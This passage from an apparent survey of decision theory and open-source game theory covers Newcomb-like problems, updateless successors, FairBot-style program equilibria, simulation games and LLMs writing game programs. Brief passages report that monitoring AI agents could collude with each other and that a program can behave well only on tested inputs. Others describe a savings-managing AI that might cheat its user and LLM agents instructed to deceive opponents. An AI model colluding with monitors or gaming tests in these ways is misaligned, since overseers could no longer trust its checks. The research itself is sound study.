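Finnveden adds in passing that the updateless agent would be a much better choice if each side could see what the other had deployed. How much better depends on how the agents react to what they see. Suppose an updateless agent pays only if it sees another updateless agent. If Alice deploys one, there is an even chance that Bob does too. In that case both agents pay and she gains $9. Otherwise neither pays, so her expected gain is $4.50. If she deploys the agent that keeps, Bob's successor sees this and never pays her, so her expected gain is zero and the ranking is reversed.

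The successors don't need to see each other clearly. Let *v* be the probability that each identifies the other correctly.

- Alice's updateless agent meets its counterpart half the time. It then receives $10 with probability *v* and pays $1 with probability *v*. The other half of the time, it pays an agent that keeps with probability 1 − *v*. The total is 5*v* − 0.5 dollars.
- Her agent that keeps receives $10 only if Bob has an updateless agent and that agent misidentifies it, which is worth 5(1 − *v*) dollars.

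The updateless agent is better if *v* is above 0.55, so the successors need to be right only slightly more than half the time.

Visibility reverses the ranking only because Bob's updateless agent makes its payment depend on what it sees. If it paid no matter what it saw, Alice would again be choosing between $4 and $5, and she would deploy the agent that keeps. This raises the question of which such rules are stable when both programs can read each other. Alice's correlation with Bob is still zero, but it no longer matters because her choice now *causes* his successor to pay or not. A CDT parent would therefore make the same choice as an EDT parent.

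### When the predictor looked

A CDT parent cares about predictors only if its choice of successor can affect what they predict. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with an agent that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. Before the copying, a CDT agent should turn itself into a cooperator, because the change will cause both copies to cooperate. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it should not change itself, because it can no longer causally affect the other copy, even though the two are certain to decide alike.

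Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would generally choose a successor that does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the handover and badly in those that began before it. Son-of-CDT can therefore sometimes cooperate even under the no-prediction assumption. It will cooperate with copies made after the handover, even though neither copy can observe the other, but not with a twin who already existed.

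A CDT agent can pay to constrain its later choice and then pay again to remove the constraint. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* imagines a CDT agent that will make its choice in Newcomb's problem at 8 a.m., after the predictor visits at 7:30. At 7 a.m., the agent would pay $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes the transparent box. At 8 a.m., if it unexpectedly got the chance, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even though it believes the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

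The date of the predictor's information matters more than the date of the forecast. Nothing Alice changes today affects a forecast made tomorrow from a brain scan taken last year. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention the extreme case of a predictor who bases the forecast on your DNA at birth. With such a predictor, CDT recommends at any point after your birth that you plan to take both boxes.

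An EDT parent would build a successor that takes one box even if she can't affect the prediction. Suppose the predictor scanned Alice on Sunday, filled the boxes based on what it expected her successor to do, and is 95 percent accurate. If Alice follows EDT, she builds a successor that takes one box, because doing so is evidence that the predictor expected it and filled the boxes accordingly. A CDT parent would build one that takes both, because the contents are already fixed.

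Building a successor that takes one box makes sense for Alice only if the predictor foresaw the handover. If the scan shows only what she would have done without a successor, her choice of successor is no evidence about what the boxes contain, so she builds one that takes both. She also builds one that takes both if she already knows what the forecast was.

| When the predictor got its information | Son-of-CDT takes | Son-of-EDT takes |
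|---|---|---|
| After the handover | One box | One box |
| Before, and the parent doesn't know the forecast | Both boxes | One box |
| Before, and the parent knows the forecast | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable in a similar way to CDT, and the bottom row of the table is an example. A CDT agent loses the benefit of a predictor once it has examined her, while an EDT agent keeps the benefit until she learns what the predictor saw. An EDT agent who expects to learn this therefore has a reason to choose her successor beforehand. The same is true when the agents are similar and there is no predictor, because once Alice has learned what Bob did, she has no reason to build a successor that pays him.

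### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why a predictor makes an updateless successor attractive. In Arbital's version, you are lost in the desert and nearly out of water when a driver pulls up. He is entirely selfish and very good at spotting lies. He will take you to town if you promise to pay him $1,000 when you arrive, but nobody can enforce the promise. You care only about yourself, and you value your life at $1,000,000.

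Once an agent is in town, paying the driver costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing. A CDT agent refuses to pay. So does an updateful EDT agent, because she already knows that she is safe. If she doesn't pay, she will conclude that the driver misread her face, not that she is still in the desert. But the driver knows that such agents don't pay once they are in town, so he leaves them in the desert. A version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the million has the same structure.

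Suppose the driver reads faces correctly with probability *a*. Before he looks at her, someone who would pay has an expected value of 999,000*a* dollars, and someone who wouldn't has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − *a*) dollars. At 90 percent accuracy, that is $899,100 against $100,000. Being someone who pays is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03 percent of the time.

An updateless agent pays in town, because "pay if he takes me there" was the best policy in the desert. An updateful agent who saw the driver coming would want to become updateless, or to send an updateless agent in her place. This is the right choice under both EDT and CDT, since the driver hasn't looked at her yet. If the driver couldn't read faces and gave lifts at random, the no-prediction assumption would hold for him, and a disposition to pay would cost $1,000 on arrival without making a lift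 more likely.

### Paying when the coin has landed badly

Unlike the hitchhiker, who gets a lift, the agent who pays in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* gets nothing in return. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it is therefore asking you for $100. Nothing else will change if you pay. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

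Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. Paying is still the better policy if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as its accuracy is above 0.505. The game at the start, in which a coin toss decided whether Alice or Bob could pay, has much the same structure, with a near-copy in place of the predictor. In both games, an updateless agent pays, and an updateful agent refuses once it knows how the coin landed, whether it follows EDT or CDT.

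Son-of-EDT falls in between, because its behaviour depends on what its parent knew. If Alice chooses her successor before she hears about the coin, she wants it to pay. If she already knows that the coin landed tails, she wants it to refuse, although an agent who used her prior from before the toss would still pay.

The main objection to paying is that you give up money for the sake of something you know didn't happen. In the hitchhiker's case, a defender of updateless policies can point out that people who pay are nearly always alive and people who don't are mostly dead. The defender can't say that here, because among people whose coin landed tails, those who pay end up $100 poorer than those who refuse, and nothing later makes up the loss.

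Soares and Fallenstein reply that an agent who selects policies can always select the policy of reacting to its observations as an updateful agent would, while an updateful agent can't always act as if it had selected a policy. So, judged by its prior, an agent who selects policies never does worse and sometimes does much better. This is true, but whether to judge by the prior is the point at issue. The $4,950 is an average over heads and tails, and someone who knows that the coin landed tails can deny that the average should still guide her.

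A symmetric version of the case puts more pressure on her. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who pay always come out $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse get nothing. But an updateful EDT agent can have her own reason to pay here, because her paying after tails is good evidence that she would have paid after heads. So paying here doesn't commit her to paying in the original case.

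The objection has less force when an agent is choosing a successor. Arbital quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who defends a woman named Rachel for taking the sure $1,000 in a Newcomb problem. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses it, but she denies that this makes her choice wrong, because she envies only the other type's options. Someone can agree with her and still build a successor of the refusing type if the predictor hasn't looked yet, because Joyce's defence is about what to do once the boxes are in front of you.

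The parent takes the risk that its prior is wrong. An updateless successor can react to ordinary evidence, such as proof that Omega cheats, because refusing cheats is the better policy under the prior. But if the prior gave far too much weight to heads, seeing tails won't correct this, and the successor will keep accepting losses for the sake of outcomes that were never likely.

### What if you might be the prediction?

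The handovers described so far are needed because an agent's later choices differ from the policy it would have chosen in advance. Cooper and colleagues study one way a CDT agent might follow that policy without changing its decision theory. A predictor may forecast your choice by simulating you. If the simulation is good enough, you can't be sure you aren't in it when you face Newcomb's boxes.

Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a CDT agent does it. With these prizes, any probability of being the simulation above 1 in 1,001 is enough. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega runs a simulation only after heads, an even chance of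 being in it makes paying worth $4,950 to a CDT agent. This equals the expected value, before the toss, of a policy of paying.

This requires the simulated agent to care about how much money the real one gets. If each cares only about what happens to itself, the simulated agent has nothing to gain from a full box. Cooper and colleagues use a model in which utility depends on the final outcome, so this problem doesn't arise.

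The chance that you are the simulation is harder to determine when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose a predictor is right 75 percent of the time because it tosses a coin, simulating you after tails and filling the box at random after heads. On one view, facing the boxes tells you nothing about the coin, so the chance of tails stays at one half and the chance that you are the simulation is one quarter. On another, called "thirding", you should count how many copies of you to expect in each situation. There is one after heads and two after tails, so the chance that you are the simulation is one third. A CDT agent takes one box on either view, with an advantage of $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

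Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to cases where other agents' behaviour depends on yours through prediction or similarity. They define the best advance policy as EDT would, by conditioning on your having that policy. If the dependence is smooth enough, a CDT agent who generalises thirding to such cases never has a reason to deviate from the best advance policy if she expects to follow it. They don't require anyone to run an actual simulation. One possible justification for this is that you should perhaps treat something that is certain to act as you do as a copy of yourself.

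But the CDT agent may be equally content with a much worse policy. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the other occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. As a thirder, Dorothea thinks she has a 6/7 chance of being one of the six simulations.

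With these beliefs, CDT allows Dorothea to stick to any of three policies: never cooperating, cooperating about 36 percent of the time, or cooperating about 88 percent of the time. The 88 percent policy is the best possible, worth about 2.19 to her in advance. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08, and the 36 percent policy is the worst possible, at about 1.68. So a CDT agent with these beliefs might already follow the best policy and not need a successor, or might settle into the worst one and see no reason to leave it.

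The approach also fails in some cases where another agent's behaviour jumps as yours changes. Cooper and colleagues show that in some of these cases, no reasonable theory about where you might be would let CDT follow the policy that would be best to choose in advance. The original version of Newcomb's problem included such a jump, because the predictor left the opaque box empty if it foresaw that you would decide by tossing a coin.

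## Agents that read or simulate each other's reasoning

If Alice and Bob can read each other's reasoning, they can cooperate without resembling each other. Each can adopt the policy of paying only someone whose policy is to pay in return. Alice's choice of policy then *causes* Bob to pay or to keep his dollar, so EDT and CDT give her the same advice, as they did when successors were visible.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, start from a version of the similarity argument for fully rational players. Anatol Rapoport made this argument in the 1960s, and Douglas Hofstadter later called it "superrationality". Barasz and colleagues consider it controversial and instead make the stronger assumption that each player has some ability to predict the other. Their players are computer programs with access to each other's code.

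### Paying only an exact copy

In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then decides whether to pay. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit a program that pays if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise keeps the dollar. The texts match, so both programs pay and each player gets $2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program keeps his dollar and she can't get more than $0. She has no reason to switch, and neither does Bob. A pair of programs with this property is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

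Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*, but McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 had already described programs of this kind. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The players need no reputation or contract, because Bob's code already determines how he will respond to Alice's.

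Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, which is game theorists' name for a result about the full range of payoffs that equilibria can produce. An outcome can be a program equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- The players can reach it by each choosing an act, or by each choosing at random with fixed probabilities.
- Each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others did their worst to her.

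In the one-dollar game, Alice can always guarantee herself at least $0 by keeping her dollar, and so can Bob. Suppose their programs have Alice pay every time and Bob pay half the time, but each program keeps the dollar if the other program's text has been changed. Alice expects 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and Bob expects $3 − $0.50 = $2.50. This is an equilibrium, because if either player switched programs, the other's program would keep its dollar and the player who switched would get at most $0. A pair of programs that always keep is also an equilibrium. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and a player who can fix a program first may be able to demand a lopsided deal.

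Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to stop the two programs from cooperating. If Alice and Bob had the same idea independently, they would almost certainly write it differently, and their programs would not cooperate. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

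### Paying when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will pay it. It pays if it finds one and keeps otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never pays a program that keeps.

Two FairBots pay each other, although each pays only if it can prove that the other does, and it seems equally consistent for both to keep. They pay because of a theorem about proof systems that include basic arithmetic, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself.

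Let P be the statement that both FairBots pay. The argument has four steps:

1. It follows from the code that if there is a proof that Bob's program pays, Alice's pays, and if there is a proof that Alice's pays, Bob's does.
2. If P is provable, then it is provable of each program that it pays. By the first step, both then pay. So the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
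4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other pays, and pays.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. It uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can check that proof and so prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, so P is provable too. Given the premise that P is true if it is provable, it follows that if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it can prove L and therefore P.

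*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates this argument, which shows that two FairBots cooperate, from the question of whether their cooperation is stable. It is stable because FairBot pays only programs that pay it. Alice would earn $3 only if she kept her dollar and Bob's FairBot still paid her, which it won't do, so no other program earns her more than $2.

The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. FairBot's mirror image keeps if it can prove that the other program keeps, and pays otherwise. Löb's theorem now implies that two of these programs both keep, so their owners get nothing, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects such surprises and lists ten open problems. One was what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image.

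*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) solves that problem for a proof system it specifies. Neither program refers to payoffs, so "pay" and "keep" are only labels. Swapping the labels throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout FairBot's code gives the mirror image. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never pays a program that keeps, so FairBot must keep and the other program must pay. FairBot's owner gets $3 and the other player loses $1.

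A real program can't search for proofs forever, so it has to stop at some maximum proof length. Two FairBots still pay each other if the limit is high enough, but Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as computationally impractical. They proved what each pair of programs would do instead of running them, and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

### Refusing programs that always pay

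FairBot also pays programs that pay everyone, so it earns $2 where it could have earned $3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which pays only if it can prove both that the other program pays PrudentBot and that the other program keeps its dollar against a program that always keeps its own. A program that pays everyone fails the second test. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

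PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second test. FairBot keeps its dollar against a program that always keeps, because there is no proof that such a program pays. But a contradictory system can prove anything, so you can only know that there is no such proof if you know that FairBot's proof system is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses a system that takes the consistency of FairBot's system as an extra axiom.

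When programs can only search for proofs up to a limited length, the same difficulty leaves some outcomes undecided. Alice's program may need to prove, within its limit, that Bob's search with the same limit will fail. Duclaux and colleagues trace several such cases to an unsolved question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that no proof up to a given length contains a contradiction.

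### Paying after a simulation

Running the other program is a more direct way to find out what it will do. But if Alice's program begins by simulating Bob's and Bob's begins by simulating Alice's, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by adding randomness. With a small probability, its program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

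Suppose Bob submits this program with a probability of 0.1.

- If Alice's program always pays, Bob's always pays too, and she earns $3 − $1 = $2.
- If Alice's program always keeps, Bob's pays only when it pays outright, so she earns 0.1 × $3 = $0.30.
- If Alice submits the same program as Bob, each simulation has a one in ten chance of ending with an outright payment. Eventually one does, and every simulation above it copies the payment. Both programs pay and she earns $2.

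Suppose Alice submits any other program, and let *p* be the probability that it pays when it faces Bob's. Bob's program pays with probability 0.1 + 0.9*p*, so Alice expects 3(0.1 + 0.9*p*) − *p*, or 0.3 + 1.7*p* dollars. This is highest when *p* is 1, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are an equilibrium.

If Bob pays outright with probability ε, Alice's expected earnings are 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*, where *p* is the probability that she pays, so she should pay if ε is below two thirds. This is equivalent to the usual threshold of one third. If Alice moves from never paying to always paying, she raises the probability that Bob pays by 1 − ε, and she should pay if this increase is greater than one third. But the increase no longer measures how alike they are, because her program causes it.

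Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A small ε limits the program's losses against a program that always keeps, which average ten cents if ε is 0.1 and one cent if ε is 0.01. But a smaller ε also increases running time. A match between two copies takes an average of 1/ε program runs for each player, which is 10 runs if ε is 0.1 and 100 if ε is 0.01.

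The basic recipe fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others nine times in ten, every run leads to 1.8 further runs on average. Let *s* be the probability that a run ever finishes. Then *s* = 0.1 + 0.9*s*², and the relevant solution is one ninth, so a run has an eight in nine chance of never finishing. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to more than two players, while ensuring that the programs finish, and to players with private information.

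A program that simulates others responds the same way to any two programs that behave identically, even if their code differs. This makes simulation robust but limits what it can achieve. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of random numbers. It also shows that simulating programs can't produce all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem without that shared source.

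| Program | Its exact copy | A copy with an added comment | A program that always pays | A program that always keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact matching** | Pays | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| **FairBot** | Pays | Pays | Pays | Keeps |
| **PrudentBot** | Pays | Pays | Keeps | Keeps |
| **Oesterheld's program, ε = 0.1** | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays 10% of the time |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether programs with different designs can cooperate with each other. Löb's theorem shows that FairBot and Oesterheld's program can. Oesterheld's program either pays outright or copies FairBot, so it is certain to pay if FairBot pays. FairBot pays if it is provable that Oesterheld's program is certain to pay. So if the statement "Oesterheld's program is certain to pay" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable,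 so both programs pay.

PrudentBot is harder to satisfy. Read strictly, its second test requires proof that the other program would keep against a program that always keeps. Oesterheld's program sometimes pays in that case, so it fails the test. PrudentBot then doesn't pay, and Oesterheld's program usually copies that choice. Two people who both want to cooperate can therefore fail because they chose programs with different safeguards.

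### When only one side can look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. Its main example is a woman with $100,000 in savings who is considering letting a company's AI manage them. If the AI is honest, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it isn't, the company takes the full $150,000, including her savings. Without simulation, the company would probably cheat her, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

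Now suppose that for $7,000, she can have the AI's code tested to find out what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company cheats 7 percent of the time. She tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. The figures follow from the fact that each side must have nothing to gain from changing its behaviour:

- Blind trust exposes her to a 7 percent chance of losing $100,000, which costs her $7,000 on average. The test costs the same.
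- Cheating succeeds only when she doesn't test, so it is worth one sixth of $150,000 to the company. This is $25,000, the same as being honest.

She expects to gain $16,250 and the company expects to gain $25,000. But in another equilibrium, the company usually cheats and she walks away without testing anything.

She doesn't test more often when testing gets cheaper. If the test costs $1,000, she still uses it five times out of six, because that rate leaves the company indifferent between cheating and not cheating. The company cheats less instead, only 1 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players if simulation is cheap enough.

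This wouldn't help Alice and Bob. In the model, the simulator always makes the best reply to what the simulation shows, and in the one-dollar game that reply is always to keep. Alice therefore has no reason to pay a Bob who simulates her unless something also commits him to rewarding her if he sees her pay, as the code does in a program game.

### When simulation makes players worse off

Simulation can also destroy cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business together and gain 100 each. One of them then protects the profits with a four-letter password. The other could try to steal the money, but has only one chance in 456,976 of guessing the password and goes to jail if the guess is wrong. Without simulation, they start the business and nobody tries to steal. If the potential thief can easily simulate the choice of password, the partner expects to lose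 the money and refuses to start the business, so neither gains the 100.

Even free and optional simulation can hurt the person who is able to use it. In another of their examples, the simulator chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, which is better for her whatever the simulator does, and the simulator replies with down and gets 2. But if she expects him to simulate her and make his best reply, she gets 1 by choosing left and 2 by choosing right. She therefore chooses right, and he gets 1 instead of 2.

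In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues also give a case in which both players do best if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff, but not by so much that it stops simulating. All these results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate, and that the simulated agent either doesn't know when it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge.

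### Imperfect glimpses

Reading another player perfectly is an extreme case. In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's theory of "translucent" players, each player settles on a plan, but the others may notice if the player departs from it. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to a game in which all players simulate each other for free, but unreliably.

To see how much translucence cooperation requires, suppose Alice and Bob both plan to pay, but if Alice changes her mind, Bob notices with probability *t* and keeps his dollar too. She gets $2 if she sticks to the plan and an average of 3(1 − *t*) dollars if she changes her mind, so she does better by paying if *t* is greater than one third. A 40 percent chance that Bob notices is therefore enough. The same calculation applies to Bob. Even if he notices no change in Alice, he would prefer to keep his dollar, but he pays because she might notice if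 he changed his mind.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), starts from the objection that full transparency is rare in the real world. In the games it studies, each program receives only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, rather than the other program's code, and can base its action on that number.

In a simplified version, suppose Alice and Bob each submit the program "pay if the score indicates we are alike", and each program gets its own score, which is right with probability *a*. Each then pays with probability *a* and expects 2*a* dollars. If Alice instead submits a program that always keeps, Bob's program pays only when its score is wrong, so she expects 3(1 − *a*) dollars. She prefers to cooperate if *a* is greater than 0.6. At 90 percent accuracy, she expects $1.80 if she cooperates and $0.30 if she doesn't.

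Although these agents cooperate because they are similar, they don't satisfy the no-prediction assumption. In the earlier example, a coin toss decided whether Alice and Bob shared a type, and the report on their similarity was independent of what Alice chose. But a similarity score for two programs depends on which program she submits, so it gives Bob's program evidence about her choice.

A score is useful only if a player can't cheat without changing it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that for any program a player might submit, she could substitute another that looks the same to her opponent but takes whichever act she likes. If this is true of both players, observing something about each other makes no difference, and the equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In the one-dollar game, both players keep. In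 one of their examples, a program has been tested only on a limited set of inputs, so its owner can make it behave well on those inputs and badly on all the others.

### How much visibility is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight simple programs, including FairBot, its mirror image, and programs that always pay or always keep. The payoffs were the same as in the one-dollar game. They simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player had to use it at least one ninth of the time.

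They then gave each program partial information about which of the eight it was facing. They measured visibility as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, and varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. When programs required 80 percent confidence, no simulated population cooperated fully at a visibility of 0.47, but every one did at 0.48. Programs that required 50 percent confidence needed a visibility of 0.14, or 0.07 when the information was based on similarity in code rather than behavior. Programs that required certainty needed full visibility.

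The sharp thresholds suggest that a small change in what agents can see of each other may have a large effect. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because AI agents meant to check on each other might use the same information to collude. But the exact figures depend on the choice of eight programs. They also depend on a convention for two pairs of programs whose outcome depends on the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the opposite convention, full cooperation still appears at high visibility but no longer at a single threshold.

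### Language models in program games

Language models can both read and write code, so researchers have begun to test them in program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models understand strategies written as code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 12 models tested, was right 88 percent of the time. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy was still 84 percent. Some models needed to reason step by step to do well. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 40 to 80 percent when it did.

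This is well above the 60 percent that Alice and Bob needed from their similarity scores, but the task was easier than playing a program game, in which a model has to predict how the other program will treat *its own* program. Probably few of the 239 programs were written to mislead a reader, whereas an opponent's program might be.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents saw the code their opponent had used in the previous stage and wrote new programs, which played ten rounds of a game. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents had instructions to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, but didn't do much better than their opponents.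 In simulated evolution with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over a population and remain stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents instructed only to maximise their score displaced the other two types.

These results don't show that the models cooperated because they could read code. In a ten-round game, players can also sustain cooperation by punishing defection in later rounds, and the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Their programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Only 9.9 percent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program, but the agents mostly reacted while writing a new program, instead of writing one that would read the opponent's code during play. A single-round game would be a better test,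 because a program could reward a cooperative opponent only by recognising it from its code.

Some earlier evidence also suggests that readable code isn't enough for cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which agents that were transparent to each other and learned by trial and error failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

### What each player has to know

Alice needs an estimate of d under the no-prediction assumption, but not in a program game, because her program can work out how Bob's program responds to it and choose accordingly. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or look for proofs in different formal systems.

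Knowing what the other player does has opposite effects in the two settings. An updateful EDT agent linked to Bob only by similarity keeps her dollar once she learns that he has paid, but FairBot pays because it has established that Bob's program pays. This knowledge doesn't lead FairBot to keep its dollar, because its code already fixes its response.

Program players also have to worry that the other side might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it, as Kovařík and colleagues note. Suppose Alice submits FairBot, and Bob appears to have done the same, but there is a probability *u* that his real program always keeps. She expects 2(1 − *u*) − *u*, or 2 − 3*u* dollars. If she submitted a program that always keeps, she would get nothing, whichever program Bob is really running. So she should submit FairBot if *u* is below two thirds. Correlated agents don't have this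 problem, because neither relies on anything the other reveals.

In both settings, the players have to settle on compatible terms without talking. Correlated agents need to know which of Bob's acts is analogous to each of Alice's. Program players need to submit programs that accept the same deal. If Alice's program accepts only a deal in which Bob pays every time, and Bob's accepts only one in which he pays half the time, they may end up with no deal, although both players would have preferred either deal to none.

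Finally, Alice still needs some idea of what Bob is likely to submit, because no program is best against every opponent. Bob could, for example, submit a program that pays only programs that always keep. Against that program, FairBot earns nothing and a program that always keeps earns $3. If Alice thinks Bob's program is either this one or FairBot, she should submit FairBot as long as she is more than 60 percent confident that his is FairBot.

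## Commitments, threats and the wish to be unpredictable

If Alice and Bob can read each other's reasoning, they can reward each other for cooperating, as two FairBots do. But they can also pressure each other. If Bob can foresee how Alice will respond, for example, he can choose his demands accordingly. The no-prediction assumption rules out both the rewards and the pressure. Finnveden suspects that without this assumption, his advice about what evidence a successor should gather would need many more caveats.

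### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or drive on. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob yields | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | $2, $2 | $1, $3 |
| **Alice drives on** | $3, $1 | $0, $0 |

The earlier game of high and low claims had the same payoffs. Neither act dominates, because each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

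Suppose first that nobody can predict anyone. If Alice follows CDT and thinks Bob will yield with probability *q*, yielding is worth 1 + *q* dollars to her and driving on is worth 3*q*. She yields if *q* is below one half.

If she follows EDT, she needs two probabilities: p₁, that Bob yields given that she yields, and p₀, that he yields given that she drives on. Yielding is better if 1 + p₁ > 3p₀, which is the same as d > 2p₀ − 1. If Bob is a near-copy who matches her 90 percent of the time, she expects $1.90 from yielding and $0.30 from driving on, so she yields. Unlike in the one-dollar game, her choice depends on p₀ as well as d. If she is 95 percent sure that Bob will yield whatever she does, she expects $2.85 from driving on and $1.95 from yielding, so she drives on.

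Suppose Alice can throw her steering wheel out of the window before the game starts. Bob would yield if he saw her do it, but under the no-prediction assumption he can't see this or anything else that correlates with it, so it can't change his mind. If Alice is a CDT agent, throwing out the wheel is worth exactly as much to her as driving on. If she is an EDT agent and Bob is a near-copy of her, throwing it out is evidence that he has thrown out his wheel too, so she expects only $0.30. She might still want to commit in order to bind her later self, as she did with the sealed envelopes.

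### When Bob can predict Alice

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study a version of chicken in which one driver perfectly predicts the other's policy and makes the best reply to it. The other driver sees this move before making her own. If Bob is the predictor, the outcome depends on what Alice would do if she saw him driving on:

- If she would yield, he drives on. He gets $3 and she gets $1.
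- If she would drive on regardless, he yields. She gets $3 and he gets $1.

An updateful Alice yields once she sees Bob driving on, because $1 is better than nothing. Bob foresees this, so he drives on. An updateless Alice follows the policy of never yielding. Bob foresees that too, so he yields and they don't crash.

Bob's predictions needn't be perfect for Alice to gain from never yielding. Suppose they are right with probability *a* and he always acts on them. If Alice never yields, she expects 3*a* dollars. If she yields whenever he drives on, she expects *a* + 3(1 − *a*), or 3 − 2*a* dollars. Never yielding is better if *a* is above 0.6.

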